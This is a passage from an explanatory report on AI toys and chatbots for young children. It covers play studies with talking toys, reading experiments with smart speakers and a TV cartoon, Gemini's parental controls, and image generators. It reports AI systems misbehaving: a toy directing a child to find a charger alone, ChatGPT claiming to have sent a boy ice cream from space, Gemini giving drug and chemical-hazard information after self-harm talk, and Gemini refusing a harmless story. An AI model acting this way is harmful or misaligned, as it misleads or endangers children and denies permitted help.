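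The children soon had the same trouble taking turns with the toys as the younger children in London. The toys kept talking when the children tried to interrupt, and asked what the children would like to do today when they had already asked for a story. The researchers had taught the children to end a conversation by saying "go to sleep", but when one boy said "go to bed", the toy carried on. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". A small child might also say "go to sleep" in a bedtime game, and so could switch the toy off by accident.

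When the toy failed, the children repeated themselves, spoke louder, reworded their requests, and shook or banged it. They also tested it with hard sums. One boy said it was "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12".

Some of this testing turned into taunting. Children called the toys ugly or dumb and joked about throwing them into the ocean, and the toys responded with friendliness or an apology. One boy said repeatedly that he wanted to kill Grok, which the toy misheard as "killing rocks". Dangol and colleagues worry that an always pleasant toy gives children none of the feedback a playmate would. They also point out that breaking toys and pretend aggression are part of normal play, and the study did not look at whether the children behaved differently towards people afterwards.

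The children who used ToyTalk had more control, because they could set a toy's job, personality and rules. Most designed kind, supportive characters with rules about how to treat others. In conversation they mainly tested who the toy was and what it knew. When an answer wasn't what they expected, they usually corrected it, persisted or asked again, and few went back to change the settings. Some wrong answers may have been deliberate, because the software let teachers insert factual errors for the children to catch.

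Children of very different ages had trouble getting Curio's toys to listen, which suggests that the toys' design is at least partly responsible. The older children had more ways to respond. They could reword a request, compare experiences with friends or decide that the toy was "fake". This does not establish that younger children are more easily confused, because age was not the only difference between the studies. The eight older children already knew the researchers and were used to criticising technology, and three of them used AI every day.

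### Affection and attachment

The children in London hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it. A boy called it his friend, and one child suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Many parents and educators feared that children would form parasocial relationships with AI toys. In a parasocial relationship, a person feels friendship for something that cannot return it, such as a cartoon character. One practitioner described a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't".

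Goodacre cautioned that the children's behaviour might simply reflect their vivid imaginations. Small children also kiss ordinary teddy bears, and the study didn't include one for comparison, so it can't show how much the talking added. The sessions were too short to show a lasting bond. A hug is also weak evidence of attachment, since one girl in the American design group hugged a toy when it told her its favourite number but also joked about sending it to the dump.

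A toy that answers may still be different. Oh and colleagues explain that people often apply social expectations to technology that communicates like a person, even when they know it isn't one. Curio says much the same about its own products, telling parents that the brain treats something that responds in real time as a social partner, and that younger children especially come to treat AI toys more like friends than toys.

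An observation from Brookings, an American research institute, covers a longer period. Two children aged 5 and 6 named an AI toy "Gremmy", tied a bow round its ear and tucked it into a doll's bed. They came back to it throughout the day, and days later one of them mentioned something it had taught her. Most of this could have happened with any doll, but when the battery ran out, the toy told the 5-year-old to find a charger. He began searching the house, and the toy didn't suggest that he ask an adult. Children decide for themselves when an ordinary doll is hungry or tired, but this toy actually needed charging and told the child to see to it. This was one family, but it shows how a toy could direct a child's behaviour through the child's care for it.

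A parasocial bond isn't necessarily harmful. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *AI Knocking* (2024) notes that young children easily form such bonds with on-screen characters and smart speakers, and that these bonds can improve learning. Researchers therefore need to find out what the bond replaces and how the toy uses it. They could follow children for several months and record whether a child goes to the toy or to a parent when upset, and what the child says about the toy's feelings outside the game. Giving some families the same plush toy without the voice would show what the conversation adds. The Cambridge sessions show only that children become affectionate towards a talking toy within minutes, which is compatible with either explanation.

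### The recommendations and the response

Goodacre and Gibson addressed their recommendations to five groups, which The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* summarises:

- Families should look into a toy's features, purpose, benefits and risks.
- Early-years practitioners should use their networks to draw attention to AI toys for young children.
- Toy makers should design for children's best interests, including their psychological safety and their rights.
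- Model providers should give access only to developers who can demonstrate ethical design principles.
- Regulators should limit toys' ability to affirm friendship with young children.

The researchers also want makers to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before selling them. The study supports this, since fourteen short sessions were enough to find that Gabbo couldn't handle being given a present or a parent joining in, and a company could run the same kind of test before a launch. The case for limiting friendship talk rests more on caution, because nobody has yet measured how such talk affects children this young.

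The researchers advise parents to keep AI toys in shared family rooms and to play alongside the child, talking about what the toy says. This is sensible, although Gabbo performed worst when an adult joined the conversation. Parents may do better to listen and step in when the toy has misunderstood.

The report also calls for clearer privacy policies and new safety marks on packaging. Goodacre told Spichak that she would like labels, similar to nutrition labels, that list the toy's language model, its training data and its guardrails. Kumma's buyers could have learned from such a label which model the toy used. But most parents would struggle to judge a toy by the name of its model, so a mark based on tests with children would probably be more useful.

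Curio told WIRED that it welcomes independent research and that misunderstandings and limits in imaginative play are areas where the technology continues to improve. Its toys still had trouble with interruptions when the American children used them in October 2025, about six months after the London sessions.

The Childhood Trust later took the findings to Parliament. Its *House of Commons Roundtable Discussion on AI Research* lists LEGO and the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the UK's product safety regulator, among the participants. Everyone agreed that products for young children should never be harmful, but the charity's account mentions no commitment to test them.

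## Experiments in which a talking program reads with preschool children

Many parents and educators in the Cambridge study hoped that AI toys would help children learn to communicate. The best support for that hope comes from experiments with a smart speaker and a television cartoon. Ying Xu, an education researcher now at Harvard, led most of these experiments. Her team built programs that tell a story, stop to ask the child a question, and respond to the answer.

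The programs copy dialogic reading, in which an adult pauses while reading a picture book to ask open questions and builds on what the child says. A meta-analysis cited in *Interactive Elaborative Storytelling* found that when adults read this way, children gained 0.42 standard deviations in general vocabulary and 0.59 in the words they could produce themselves. A gain of half a standard deviation would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 69th.

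### Three bears and a smart speaker

In 2019 Xu's team recruited children aged three to six from five childcare centres. Each child turned the pages of the picture book *Three Bears in a Boat* while either a Google Home Mini speaker or an adult read it aloud. The reader either read straight through or stopped to ask nine questions and respond to the answers. The adults followed the same script as the speaker.

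The researchers assigned the children to the four groups at random and tested their understanding straight afterwards with a different set of questions. They also split the recordings into five-second segments and counted those in which the child talked about the story. Xu, Aubele, Vigil and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, report these averages for 117 children:

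| Who read, and how | Children | Comprehension score (out of 23) | Segments with talk about the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, with questions | 33 | 11.6 | 13% |
| Adult, with questions | 31 | 11.2 | 18% |
| Speaker, story only | 27 | 8.7 | 3% |
| Adult, story only | 26 | 9.9 | 9% |

After adjusting for age, vocabulary and experience with voice technology, the researchers found that the questions raised comprehension by 0.51 standard deviations, and that who asked them made no significant difference. Children scored lowest when the speaker only narrated, although the difference between them and the children who heard an adult read straight through could be due to chance.

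The earlier paper *Same benefits, different communication patterns* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) covers 90 children in three of these groups. The group sizes and vocabulary scores match, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation. In the earlier analysis, the adult's questions raised comprehension by 0.64 standard deviations over a plain reading, and the speaker's questions raised it by 0.44. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but with so few children, the true difference could be anywhere from a small advantage for the speaker to more than half a standard deviation in the adult's favour.

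A separate experiment in Beijing makes the result more convincing. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues used the same four-group design with 148 children from less well-off families, with an average age of nearly six. The chatbot improved story comprehension and word learning, and its support was comparable to an adult's.

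### What children said to each partner

Children gave longer answers to the adult than to the speaker, but only when the question was hard. They used about three words with either partner to answer simple questions, such as what the bears broke. For questions that required them to infer or summarise, such as how the bears searched for the shell, they used an average of 7.8 words with the adult and 5.8 with the speaker. Their answers to the adult were also more varied and more relevant. They answered correctly about equally often, 52% of the time with the adult and 51% with the speaker.

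The children spoke more clearly to the speaker, scoring 1.93 against 1.87 on a two-point scale. Xu and colleagues suggest that children articulate more carefully when they think a listener may have trouble understanding them. This could be useful practice, but the difference was small.

Children also made fewer unrelated remarks to the speaker. The researchers treat such remarks as a possible sign of distraction, and children who made more of them tended to understand the story less well. But a child who interrupts the story to say she wants a snack is also practising conversation, and a parent would answer her.

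### Why the reply matters

Xu's team then put the same kind of dialogue into *Elinor Wonders Why*, a science cartoon from the US public broadcaster PBS. In one episode, Elinor improves a cardboard car for a race and asks the viewer how they made it go faster. Software transcribes the child's answer and sorts it into one of several preset categories, such as the car's shape, colour or engine.

If the child mentions the shape, Elinor confirms the answer and explains what "streamlined" means. If the child is wrong or doesn't know, she gives a hint by listing the changes they tried (the colour, a cupholder and the shape) and asking which one worked. After a second wrong answer, she explains. If the child says nothing, she offers some encouragement, then explains, and the episode continues.

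The question directs the child's attention to the cause of the car's speed just after the child has seen it. The reply corrects a misunderstanding before the story moves on. The hint makes the question easier but still leaves the child to work out the answer.

In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues tested how much responding to children's answers adds. They compared three versions of two episodes with 246 children, aged 6.2 on average, at a US charter school. In one version, Elinor responded to each child's answers. In another, she asked the same questions, waited a fixed time and gave a generic reply, as Dora does in *Dora the Explorer*. The third was the ordinary broadcast.

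On a 45-point science test, the children averaged 28.4 with the responsive Elinor, 26.9 with the generic one and 25.1 with the broadcast. After adjustment, the responsive version beat the broadcast by 0.32 standard deviations and the generic version by 0.16, so questions with generic replies produced about half of the total gain. The responsive version's advantage over the generic one is less certain than its advantage over the broadcast. The p-value for the comparison with the generic version was 0.046, but it rose to 0.06 when the researchers included four very low-scoring children they had originally excluded.

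Responding to the children also kept them talking. With each new question, the odds that a child would answer rose by 5.0% in the responsive version and fell by 0.5% in the generic one. Timing may account for part of this. In an earlier experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, children answered 35% of Mickey Mouse's questions when he praised them after a fixed ten-second wait, and 73% when a hidden experimenter triggered the praise as soon as they finished speaking.

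However, children do not always need a real reply to learn from a story. In *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading*, children learned plot details and new words equally well from a live reader, a video call and a prerecorded reader. A reply that fits what the child said may matter more when the child could misunderstand something, such as why a car goes faster.

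The conversational programs also gave children more information. *Contingent interaction with a television character promotes children's science learning and engagement* (Xu, Vigil and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier trial in which 77 children aged four to six watched an episode about honey. The conversational version ran for 15 minutes, four minutes longer than the broadcast, and Elinor explained the answers that children missed. Children who watched this version scored 0.33 standard deviations higher after adjustment, a borderline statistically significant difference. Some of that gain may have come from the extra explanation, which a longer ordinary episode could also have provided.

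### Younger children and weaker speakers

In the honey trial, four-year-olds answered 68% of Elinor's questions, averaging 1.7 words per answer, while six-year-olds answered 93%, averaging 3.1 words. The software correctly transcribed 72% of the four-year-olds' words, compared with 85% of the six-year-olds'. It still sorted 80% of the four-year-olds' answers into the right category, because an answer can keep its meaning when one word is wrong. The researchers found no significant difference by age in how much the conversation helped, but only 21 of the children were four.

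It is also unclear whether these programs would help the children who need it most. They hold the most promise for families with little time or confidence to read together, but in Beijing the comprehension benefit depended on a child's language skills, according to the title of the paper by Cheng and colleagues. At-risk children also gained less from dialogic reading with adults in the meta-analysis. In the honey trial, however, children who spoke a language other than English at home seemed to benefit more, though this could be chance.

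Xu's story experiment cannot settle the matter because the children in it had unusually large vocabularies, with a median score at the 83rd percentile for their age.

### Trials with generative models

Xu's programs used AI to recognise speech and classify answers, but selected their replies from a stored set, so they were not generative AI. Some newer studies use generative models with young children, but these studies are small.

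*Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 67 children aged 5 to 8, who were learning English as a foreign language, read an e-book either with a parent or with a program running on a large language model. The children who read with the program did better on reading comprehension, and the two groups did about equally well on vocabulary and retelling the story, in both immediate and delayed tests. Children paid more visual attention with the program, but showed more feeling and talked more about the story with their parents. The result may depend on the language, because some parents may not have been confident readers of English. Many of the children were also past preschool age.

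Antony, Cao and colleagues (*ELLA*, 2026) worked with parents and teachers to design a storytelling robot called ELLA, which they lent to ten children aged 4 to 6 to use at home for eight days. Parents chose four words to teach and themes that their child liked, and a language model wrote stories around them. One story used the television series *Fancy Nancy* to teach the word "sympathy". The robot told at most four stories a day, each lasting five or six minutes, and asked questions during them.

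Antony and colleagues report initial evidence that ELLA supports language learning. Six of the ten children were under six, and four of the ten had autism or a speech delay or were being assessed for a developmental condition. That variety is useful for testing a design, but ten children are too few to show who benefits. All of them had the robot, so there was no comparison group to show what they would have learned without it.

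*Implementation of a Generative AI-Powered Digital Interactive Platform for Clinical Language Therapy* describes a six-week pilot of a tablet program with 22 children aged 2 to 12 who had delayed or impaired language. Nineteen children completed the pilot, and only the five who used the program for more than 15 hours made significant gains. The pilot had no control group, and families who found time for 15 hours of practice may have helped their children in other ways too.

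Surveys have larger samples but don't test children. Guo and Gao (2026), in *Generative AI-Assisted Preschool Instruction and Children's Creative Learning Engagement*, surveyed 486 Chinese preschool teachers and linked interactive uses of generative AI to greater motivation in children. A survey taken at one time cannot show which caused the other, and teachers who like the technology may rate its effects more generously.

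### Why this is weak evidence for AI toys

Xu's team prepared for one story at a time. Before the speaker experiment, they tested the nine questions with 20 children over three rounds and added unexpected answers to those the program would accept. When the program asked what would happen with the weather, many children said "scary" instead of "stormy", so the team added that answer too. A toy maker cannot prepare this way for a conversation about anything a child might mention.

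Mistakes also did less harm. Whenever the television software misclassified an answer in the honey trial, it had failed to recognise a valid one, and Elinor gave a generic but harmless reply. A generative toy that mishears a child can give a fluent answer to something the child never said, as Gabbo may have done with the sad three-year-old.

In these sessions, the story took 15 to 20 minutes, an adult stayed in the room, and there was no reason for the program to keep the child talking after the last page. The researchers then tested understanding of that particular story or episode. A child can remember why the bears stopped at an island without gaining any general language skills.

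The ability to talk also doesn't make a toy educational. Xu and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 voice apps, which found that many of the apps claiming to help with language learning were not based on research. A toy with a well-designed reading mode could plausibly produce results like Xu's, but one built for open-ended chat would need its own trial. ELLA suggests a compromise in which the model generates the story but parents and researchers decide what the story should teach.

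### Robots with infants and toddlers

Results from four-year-olds may not apply to toddlers. Xu and colleagues note that very young children learn less from video than from a person in the room, and that researchers often treat age three as the point by which this gap has narrowed substantially for many tasks.

*Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 studies of children aged 2 to 35 months. Researchers mainly used the robots to study how children think, rather than to read with them. For instance, they tested whether children follow a robot's gaze, copy its actions or regard it as alive. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, and in 24 of them the robot performed preprogrammed movements.

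In the review, children could learn from robots in some situations but not in others. They often understood a robot better when it interacted with them and responded to what they did, which fits Xu's finding that replies help. But the review covered only robots with eyes and work published up to May 2023, so it gives little guidance on whether months of conversation with a generative toy would help a two-year-old's speech.

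### Whether a machine's reply counts as social interaction

Researchers disagree about whether a child's conversation with such a program is really social. Bailey, Patel and Gurari (2021), in *A Perspective on Building Ethical Datasets for Children's Conversational Agents*, argue that conversational agents can act as social peers from whom children learn. The agents listen, pause and respond, and children communicate with them in many of the same ways as with people. Çeri and Yılmaz hold that the exchange only looks social, because the machine has no feelings.

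The trials show that a reading partner doesn't need feelings to help a child follow a story. This supports what Bailey and colleagues say about learning, and Çeri and Yılmaz do not deny that AI may help children learn. They drew their evidence for learning benefits from secondary and higher education, so Xu's experiments strengthen that part of their case for young children.

However, the adults in the story experiment had to keep to the speaker's script, so they could not follow a child's remark onto another subject. The experiment is therefore a limited guide to how the speaker compares with an ordinary parent, who might do better by adapting to the child or worse by not asking any questions.

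The 2025 trial did use real parents, and children still understood the story better with the program, but they talked about it less, as they had with the smart speaker. Children may talk less to machines because a machine doesn't look at them or gesture as a person does, or because they are less used to talking to devices, in which case the difference should shrink with practice.

None of these trials tested the social skills that Çeri and Yılmaz fear will suffer, so the central part of their argument is still plausible but untested. In the honey trial, children who could talk with Elinor rated her as more responsive than broadcast viewers did (4.0 against 2.8 out of 6), but they were no more attached to her. Conversation evidently doesn't always deepen attachment at once, though one episode is too short to show that it never does.

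Çeri and Yılmaz also accept that AI can support development if it behaves predictably, is used for a limited time and for a particular skill, does not replace contact with people, and is directed with an adult's help. Xu's reading sessions met most of these conditions, although the adult in the room mostly stayed out of the conversation. A toy that a child talks to alone, for company, meets few of them.

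### What happens over months and years

Most of these studies tested children minutes after a single session or episode. Antony and colleagues describe the longest one with a comparison group, a two-month robot programme for preschoolers. Children in the programme gained more in storytelling, word recognition and retelling than children who used a tablet program, but the researchers did not compare the robot with a parent.

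None of the studies followed children for a year, so it is unknown whether regular reading with a program gives a child a larger vocabulary by the start of school, makes learning to read easier, or changes how the child talks to other people. Its effects on friendships, emotional control and lasting attachment to the machine are also unknown.

The program's value depends largely on what it replaces. Even a small gain is worth having on evenings when nobody else would have read to the child. But if the program takes over a bedtime story that a parent used to read, the child may lose some of the longer answers and shared feeling that the trials found when children read with people. To measure this, researchers could randomly assign families to have a reading program for a school year, record how often the parents still read aloud, and give the children standard language tests before and after.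 They would also need to keep the same model throughout, because a mid-year update could mean they were testing two different programs.

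## Google's Gemini for under-13s and what parents can oversee

In the reading experiments, researchers prepared every question and an adult stayed in the room. A family using a general chatbot has only the provider's settings and whatever attention a parent can spare. Google's Gemini is a good test of how much these can do because it was the first major chatbot for children under 13, according to Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13*.

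Google told parents in an April 2025 email that Gemini would become available to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, Google's parental control app. 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025) reports that Google suggested using Gemini for homework help, questions and stories, and asked parents to remind children that it isn't human.

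At first, children had access to Gemini unless a parent turned it off. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, and the campaign group Fairplay objected in *Potential COPPA Violations in Google’s Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children* (2025), letters also signed by dozens of other organisations. The two groups asked Google to halt the launch and asked US regulators to investigate whether the company needed parents' consent first.

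### What a child's account allows

Google has now reversed the default. It tells parents that they must switch Gemini on before a child under 13 can use it, and that they will get an email when the child first does so. It is not clear whether the complaint prompted this change. Google's pages are also inconsistent. A general help page still describes turning access off, and further down says that accounts managed through Family Link can't use Gemini's website at all. The instructions for parents are more detailed and probably the better guide.

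Those instructions give no minimum age, so a parent could apparently turn on Gemini for a three-year-old. Google does not offer Gemini on supervised accounts in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. A parent there who wants a small child to try it would have to use an adult's account.

| | Child's account (under 13) | Parent's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Extra filters for minors | Yes | No |
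| History of chats | None, though Google keeps chats for 72 hours | On by default, for 18 months |
| Chats help train Google's models | Only if someone sends feedback | Yes by default, but voice recordings only if the user agrees |
| "Hey Google" wakes Gemini | No | Yes |

Children under 13 cannot use Keep Activity, the Gemini setting that saves chats. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes how Google treats adult accounts with the setting off, and the table is based on the assumption that it treats children's accounts the same way. Common Sense Media reports that Google doesn't use children's conversations to improve its AI. Some features, including connections to Gmail, Google Photos and YouTube, are unavailable with the setting off.

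The missing history protects the child's privacy, but parents who sign in to the child's account won't find past chats in its activity log. Some coverage told parents otherwise; nextpit, for example, wrote that they would be able to review their child's interaction history. In November 2026, *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Gemini still could not pass on to parents what a child had said.

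Feedback is an exception to the rule on training. When a user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats, lets trained staff review them, and keeps what they review for up to three years, separated from the account. Google encourages parents and children to report bad answers. A parent who reports an alarming answer may give Google a day of the child's chats, and a small child could send feedback by accident.

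Turning Gemini off does not remove generative AI from the rest of Google's products. Common Sense Media (2026) reported in July that parents cannot turn off the AI answers in Google Search. It ran more than 2,600 searches, but on accounts set to ages 11 and 15, so its findings on the quality of the answers are weak evidence of what a four-year-old would hear from a spoken search.

Home speakers have their own settings. According to Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses*, the least strict option filters answers only for children whose voices the household has registered, so a visiting four-year-old would get unfiltered answers. The strictest option filters answers for everyone, which is simpler for a family with small children if the adults are willing to have their own answers filtered too.

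### What outside testers found

Common Sense Media tested the children's version in 2025 and rated it "High Risk" (*Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters*, September 2025). The testers concluded it was the adult product with extra filters. They easily found sexual content, frightening material and specific instructions for getting illegal drugs. The filters were also inconsistent. Gemini would not write a story about a monster chasing a girl, but it gave information about dangerous household chemicals to a user who had talked about self-harm earlier in the chat.

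Gemini gave a 5-year-old and a 12-year-old the same answers, although Google has the child's age on a supervised account. On average, the answers were at the reading level of a 15- or 16-year-old. Having the phone read them aloud would not make them easier to understand. A parent could ask Gemini for simpler language, but it would go back to long words in the next conversation.

The children's version did well at telling children that it was a computer and not a friend. It also refused to role-play, which avoids some confusion but would make it as poor at pretend play as Gabbo was. Common Sense Media advised against any chatbot for children under 5 and recommended close supervision from age 6, so its advice for five-year-olds is unclear.

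Google replied that it has specific safeguards for users under 18, consults outside experts and keeps improving its protections, according to Vitrina's *Gemini’s AI*. It may well have fixed some of the failures since the tests. Google still warns parents that its filters are not perfect and that children may see content their parents don't want them to see.

### When the child borrows a parent's phone

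A preschool child might never use a supervised account. The Guardian's *‘My son genuinely believed it was real’* (2025) describes Josh, a father in Ohio whose four-year-old had been talking about Thomas the Tank Engine for 45 minutes. Josh had chores to do, so he opened ChatGPT in voice mode and gave the boy his phone. He expected the story to end and the phone to turn itself off. Two hours later his son was still talking, and the transcript ran to more than 10,000 words.

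Gemini's extra filters for minors apply only when they are signed in to their own accounts. A child using a parent's account gets only the filters that apply to everyone, just as ChatGPT's minimum age of 13 has no effect once an adult has signed in. Google may also use transcripts of the child's spoken chats to train its models, and human reviewers may read some of them.

A parent's chats can also affect the answers a child gets, and vice versa, because Gemini has an optional memory that uses past chats, including sensitive ones, to personalise its answers. If a parent has asked about a divorce or an illness, for example, that could affect Gemini's answers to the child. A parent can avoid this by starting a temporary chat, which Google keeps for 72 hours and does not use for training, but which leaves no lasting record.

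Josh could at least see how long the conversation had been and read it afterwards. A parent who follows Google's rules and sets up a child's account gets better filters and privacy but cannot read the transcript, which is a real loss when the child is too young to report what was said.

Adult accounts also let parents set up the conversation themselves. Saral Kaushik, a software engineer in Yorkshire, told ChatGPT to pretend to be an astronaut on the International Space Station. It told his four-year-old son that it had sent him some ice cream from space, and Kaushik took a packet from the cupboard. The boy was overjoyed and believed all of it. This made Kaushik uneasy, so he explained that his son had been talking to a computer. Google's filters for minors are supposed to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person.

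### Limits, filters, transcripts and alerts

Researchers use the term parental mediation for how parents regulate, discuss and monitor a child's use of media. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes four forms that earlier studies identified for the internet: setting rules about content and time, using software to enforce limits, talking about risks, and checking afterwards what the child did. Parents can also use the technology together with the child, which matters more when the child can't read.

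Time limits would have helped Josh most. Family Link can set them for a child's Android or ChromeOS device. *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the current control for Gemini itself as "all or nothing", although unreleased code in Google's app suggests that a daily limit is coming. It is unclear whether the limit would apply when a child opens Gemini from another app.

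A timer is easy to set up, but it doesn't filter content. At the pace of the Thomas conversation, a 20-minute limit would still allow about 1,700 words, any of which could be unsuitable. When time runs out, the code displays a written message, which a preschooler can't read. To the child, the train-loving friend has stopped answering, and a parent has to comfort the upset child.

Filters and topic blocks work without a parent present, which makes them an attractive option for small children. But Google chooses the topics, and parents can't add their own. Parents who want to answer questions about God or death themselves have no setting for that. Even if they did, they would have to guess what a four-year-old might ask.

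Some questions also need more than a refusal. In one exchange that Driscoll and colleagues showed parents, a child asks to climb on the roof to see the stars better. Blocking the word "roof" would be absurd, and a bare refusal wouldn't stop the child from climbing. A good answer would explain the danger and send the child to an adult.

Parents with technical skills can gain more control by customising some adult chatbots. Ying Xu, who led many of the reading experiments, built a version of ChatGPT for her 10-year-old son that helps with maths and programming but won't discuss gaming, and she checks the transcripts. Her younger child, aged six, uses a reading program that Xu designed. Few parents have her professional expertise in children's use of AI.

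Transcripts give parents the most information but take the most time to use. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, Josh would have needed 40 minutes to read his son's conversation. Transcripts also record a child's words only as the software recognized them, including any mistakes. A ten-year-old can explain what he meant, which a four-year-old may be unable to do if he has forgotten the conversation by bedtime.

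A transcript also can't show what a child believed. Kaushik told the Guardian that he didn't fully know what his son thought ChatGPT was, and doubted the boy could put it into words. To provide a transcript, the company has to store the child's conversation, so this form of oversight requires giving up some privacy.

Alerts could spare parents from having to read their child's chats. Schenck found text in Google's app indicating that Gemini may one day notify a parent when a child's chats relate to self-harm. The app would also show the child a notice that the alerts are on. Schenck worries that this could discourage teenagers from mentioning their troubles at all. That would matter less with preschoolers, who couldn't read the notice.

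But an alert designed around self-harm would miss most of what a parent of a small child needs to know. A four-year-old is more likely to ask whether the blue liquid under the sink is juice. Software would have to recognise the danger in that question and alert a parent within seconds. If it reacted to every mention of the kitchen, parents would soon ignore the alerts. A parent would certainly also want to know if a child said that Daddy was in hospital, even though nothing is unsafe.

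### Talking about it and using it together

Google asks parents to explain that Gemini cannot think for itself or feel emotions, to tell children not to share their address, school name or family information, and to help them think critically about its answers. This advice is sensible for a ten-year-old, but a four-year-old talks about family most of the time and doesn't know which facts are sensitive. EPIC and Fairplay quote a guide in which Google tells families to "put on your thinking cap" and double-check AI's answers. They call this developmentally inappropriate for young children, who tend to trust what they hear.

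Explaining that a chatbot is a machine may also achieve less than parents expect. In one of Xu's studies, most children aged three to six thought a smart speaker was not alive, yet majorities also thought it could think and feel. A child can therefore accept that ChatGPT is a computer and still worry about hurting its feelings. The explanation takes only a few minutes and parents can repeat it as the child grows, but it may not change how a three-year-old behaves.

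When a parent and child use the chatbot together, that deals with more of these problems than any setting does. A parent who is listening can correct a misheard word, simplify a long answer and stop the conversation when it goes wrong. The child doesn't need to be able to read, or to tell the parent afterwards what happened. The Cambridge researchers advised keeping AI toys in shared rooms for the same reason.

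Supervision is difficult because it takes time. Josh handed his son his phone because he couldn't listen to any more about Thomas, and sitting beside him for two more hours would have defeated the purpose. According to the Guardian, all the parents it interviewed, including Josh, allowed their children to use ChatGPT only with help and supervision. Parents are most likely to stop supervising when they are tired or busy, which is also when the chatbot is most tempting.

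### What parents say they want

Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), the largest of three recent studies of parents' wishes, reports a December 2025 poll on AI toys. More than eight in ten parents were concerned about the toys collecting their child's personal information. Many hoped a toy would help with learning or good behaviour, though most did not want it to be a friend. The poll does not show which controls parents would use.

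Driscoll and colleagues had a language model write short exchanges between children and chatbots, asked four parents which ones were realistic, and chose 12. Most of these looked harmless at first sight. The researchers then interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 about whether each exchange worried them, how they would change the reply, and what they would want to know about it.

Besides banning certain subjects, the parents wanted the chatbot to explain its refusals, ask what a child meant, correct misunderstandings, use language suited to the child's age and send the child to a person when necessary. Many of their concerns were about replies that missed the point of a question, which a filter for explicit content would not catch. Most wanted an immediate alert, such as a text message, when a child raised a sensitive subject. They differed on how involved to be and how much of the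 conversation to see, and they wanted controls they could adapt to their family and the child's age.

The study has limits for this age group because none of the parents was asked about a child under 6. Each exchange contained only one question and one answer, so the study could not capture the gradual drift that made Kumma unsafe. Parents were also describing controls they had never used, and nobody has tested how they would feel about the alerts they wanted after many false alarms.

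Oh and colleagues' interviews with parents about pretend play give another reason to be cautious about controls in general. The parents feared they would be unable to manage a child's use of AI, and opposed it unless they could understand how the system works and what it would do to their children over time. They also considered whether AI belonged in a game at all, and technical safeguards and parental controls did not settle that for them.

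Together, the studies suggest that parents want to know what matters without having to read everything. Gemini's controls currently give them only an on/off switch and one email.

### Who does the work

Google presents parental controls as a way of respecting differences between families. *The world's information, safely explored* (2026) calls online safety for children "a partnership", and *This Father's Day, helping families build safer digital habits together* argues that Google should offer flexible guardrails and safer defaults because every household is different. This argument has some merit, since a company can't know which four-year-old has nightmares about fire, and many parents would resent a provider that made every decision for them.

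EPIC and Fairplay argue that Google uses parents' involvement to avoid its own responsibilities. They say the company that builds and profits from a complex system understands it best and should make sure it is safe before offering it to children. Parents can't inspect the model, and they can check a filter only by waiting for it to fail. Andrew McStay, who studies technology and society at Bangor University, told the Guardian that these systems "are not designed in children's best interests".

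Both sides accept that parents have a role, but they disagree mainly about what should happen when a parent does nothing. When Google launched Gemini for children, a child whose parent missed the email got access. Now a parent has to turn it on first. This protects families who never open Family Link, and everyone else needs only a few taps to allow access. But once Gemini is on, protecting the child is again up to the parent, because the product has no setting between full access and none.

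Parents also have work to do after setting up the controls. Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13* warns that parents don't get to approve updates to an app they have already allowed, even if an update adds content or asks for more data. A story app could therefore add a chatbot after a parent has approved the app. Driscoll and colleagues list separate parental controls from Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, so a family with devices from several companies has to learn each company's system.

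On 1 December 2026, Google introduced a Gemini-based assistant that lets parents change settings and understand their child's screen time by asking it. *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026) presents the assistant as a way to simplify the controls. It could help parents who have given up on the menus, but it can't retrieve conversations that Google hasn't saved.

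Families with little time or money are likely to get the least from these tools. Oh and colleagues note that managing children's technology adds to the work parents already do for their children. A parent working evening shifts can't sit beside a child or read transcripts. Family Link's device limits work only on the child's own Android or ChromeOS device, so a family that shares one phone may use the parent's account, which has none of the protections for children. These are inferences from how the tools work, since none of the three studies compared richer and poorer families.

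But parents with no time to spare may gain the most from a good chatbot, as Josh's chores suggest. Refusing to build one for young children wouldn't stop those parents from handing over their phones. A safer product would need to work well when nobody is watching. Some of the changes this requires are simple. Google already has the child's age, so it could give a five-year-old short spoken answers, end the conversation after a few minutes and refer questions about cupboards and roofs to a grown-up, without the parent having to find a setting.

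## Image generators and pictures of young children

Image generators turn a written or spoken request into a new picture. They suit small children better than chatbots in one way, because a four-year-old who would be lost in one of Gemini's long answers can understand a picture at a glance. But this also means that a child is more likely to understand an unsuitable picture than an unsuitable sentence.

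### How a request becomes a picture

*LLM-Storyteller* describes a robot that helps children aged 5 to 10 make up a story by asking them one question at a time. The system illustrates the story with SDXL, an image model that anyone can download, and adds two fixed texts to every image request. One specifies a children's cartoon in the style of the big animation studios. The other, called a negative prompt, lists things to avoid, including "scary", "dark", "violence" and "adult".

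SDXL starts with random visual noise and removes it in small steps until a picture appears. At each step it estimates the picture twice, once from the request and once from the negative prompt, then moves towards the first estimate and away from the second. Putting "scary" in the negative prompt makes a frightening picture less likely but does not rule one out.

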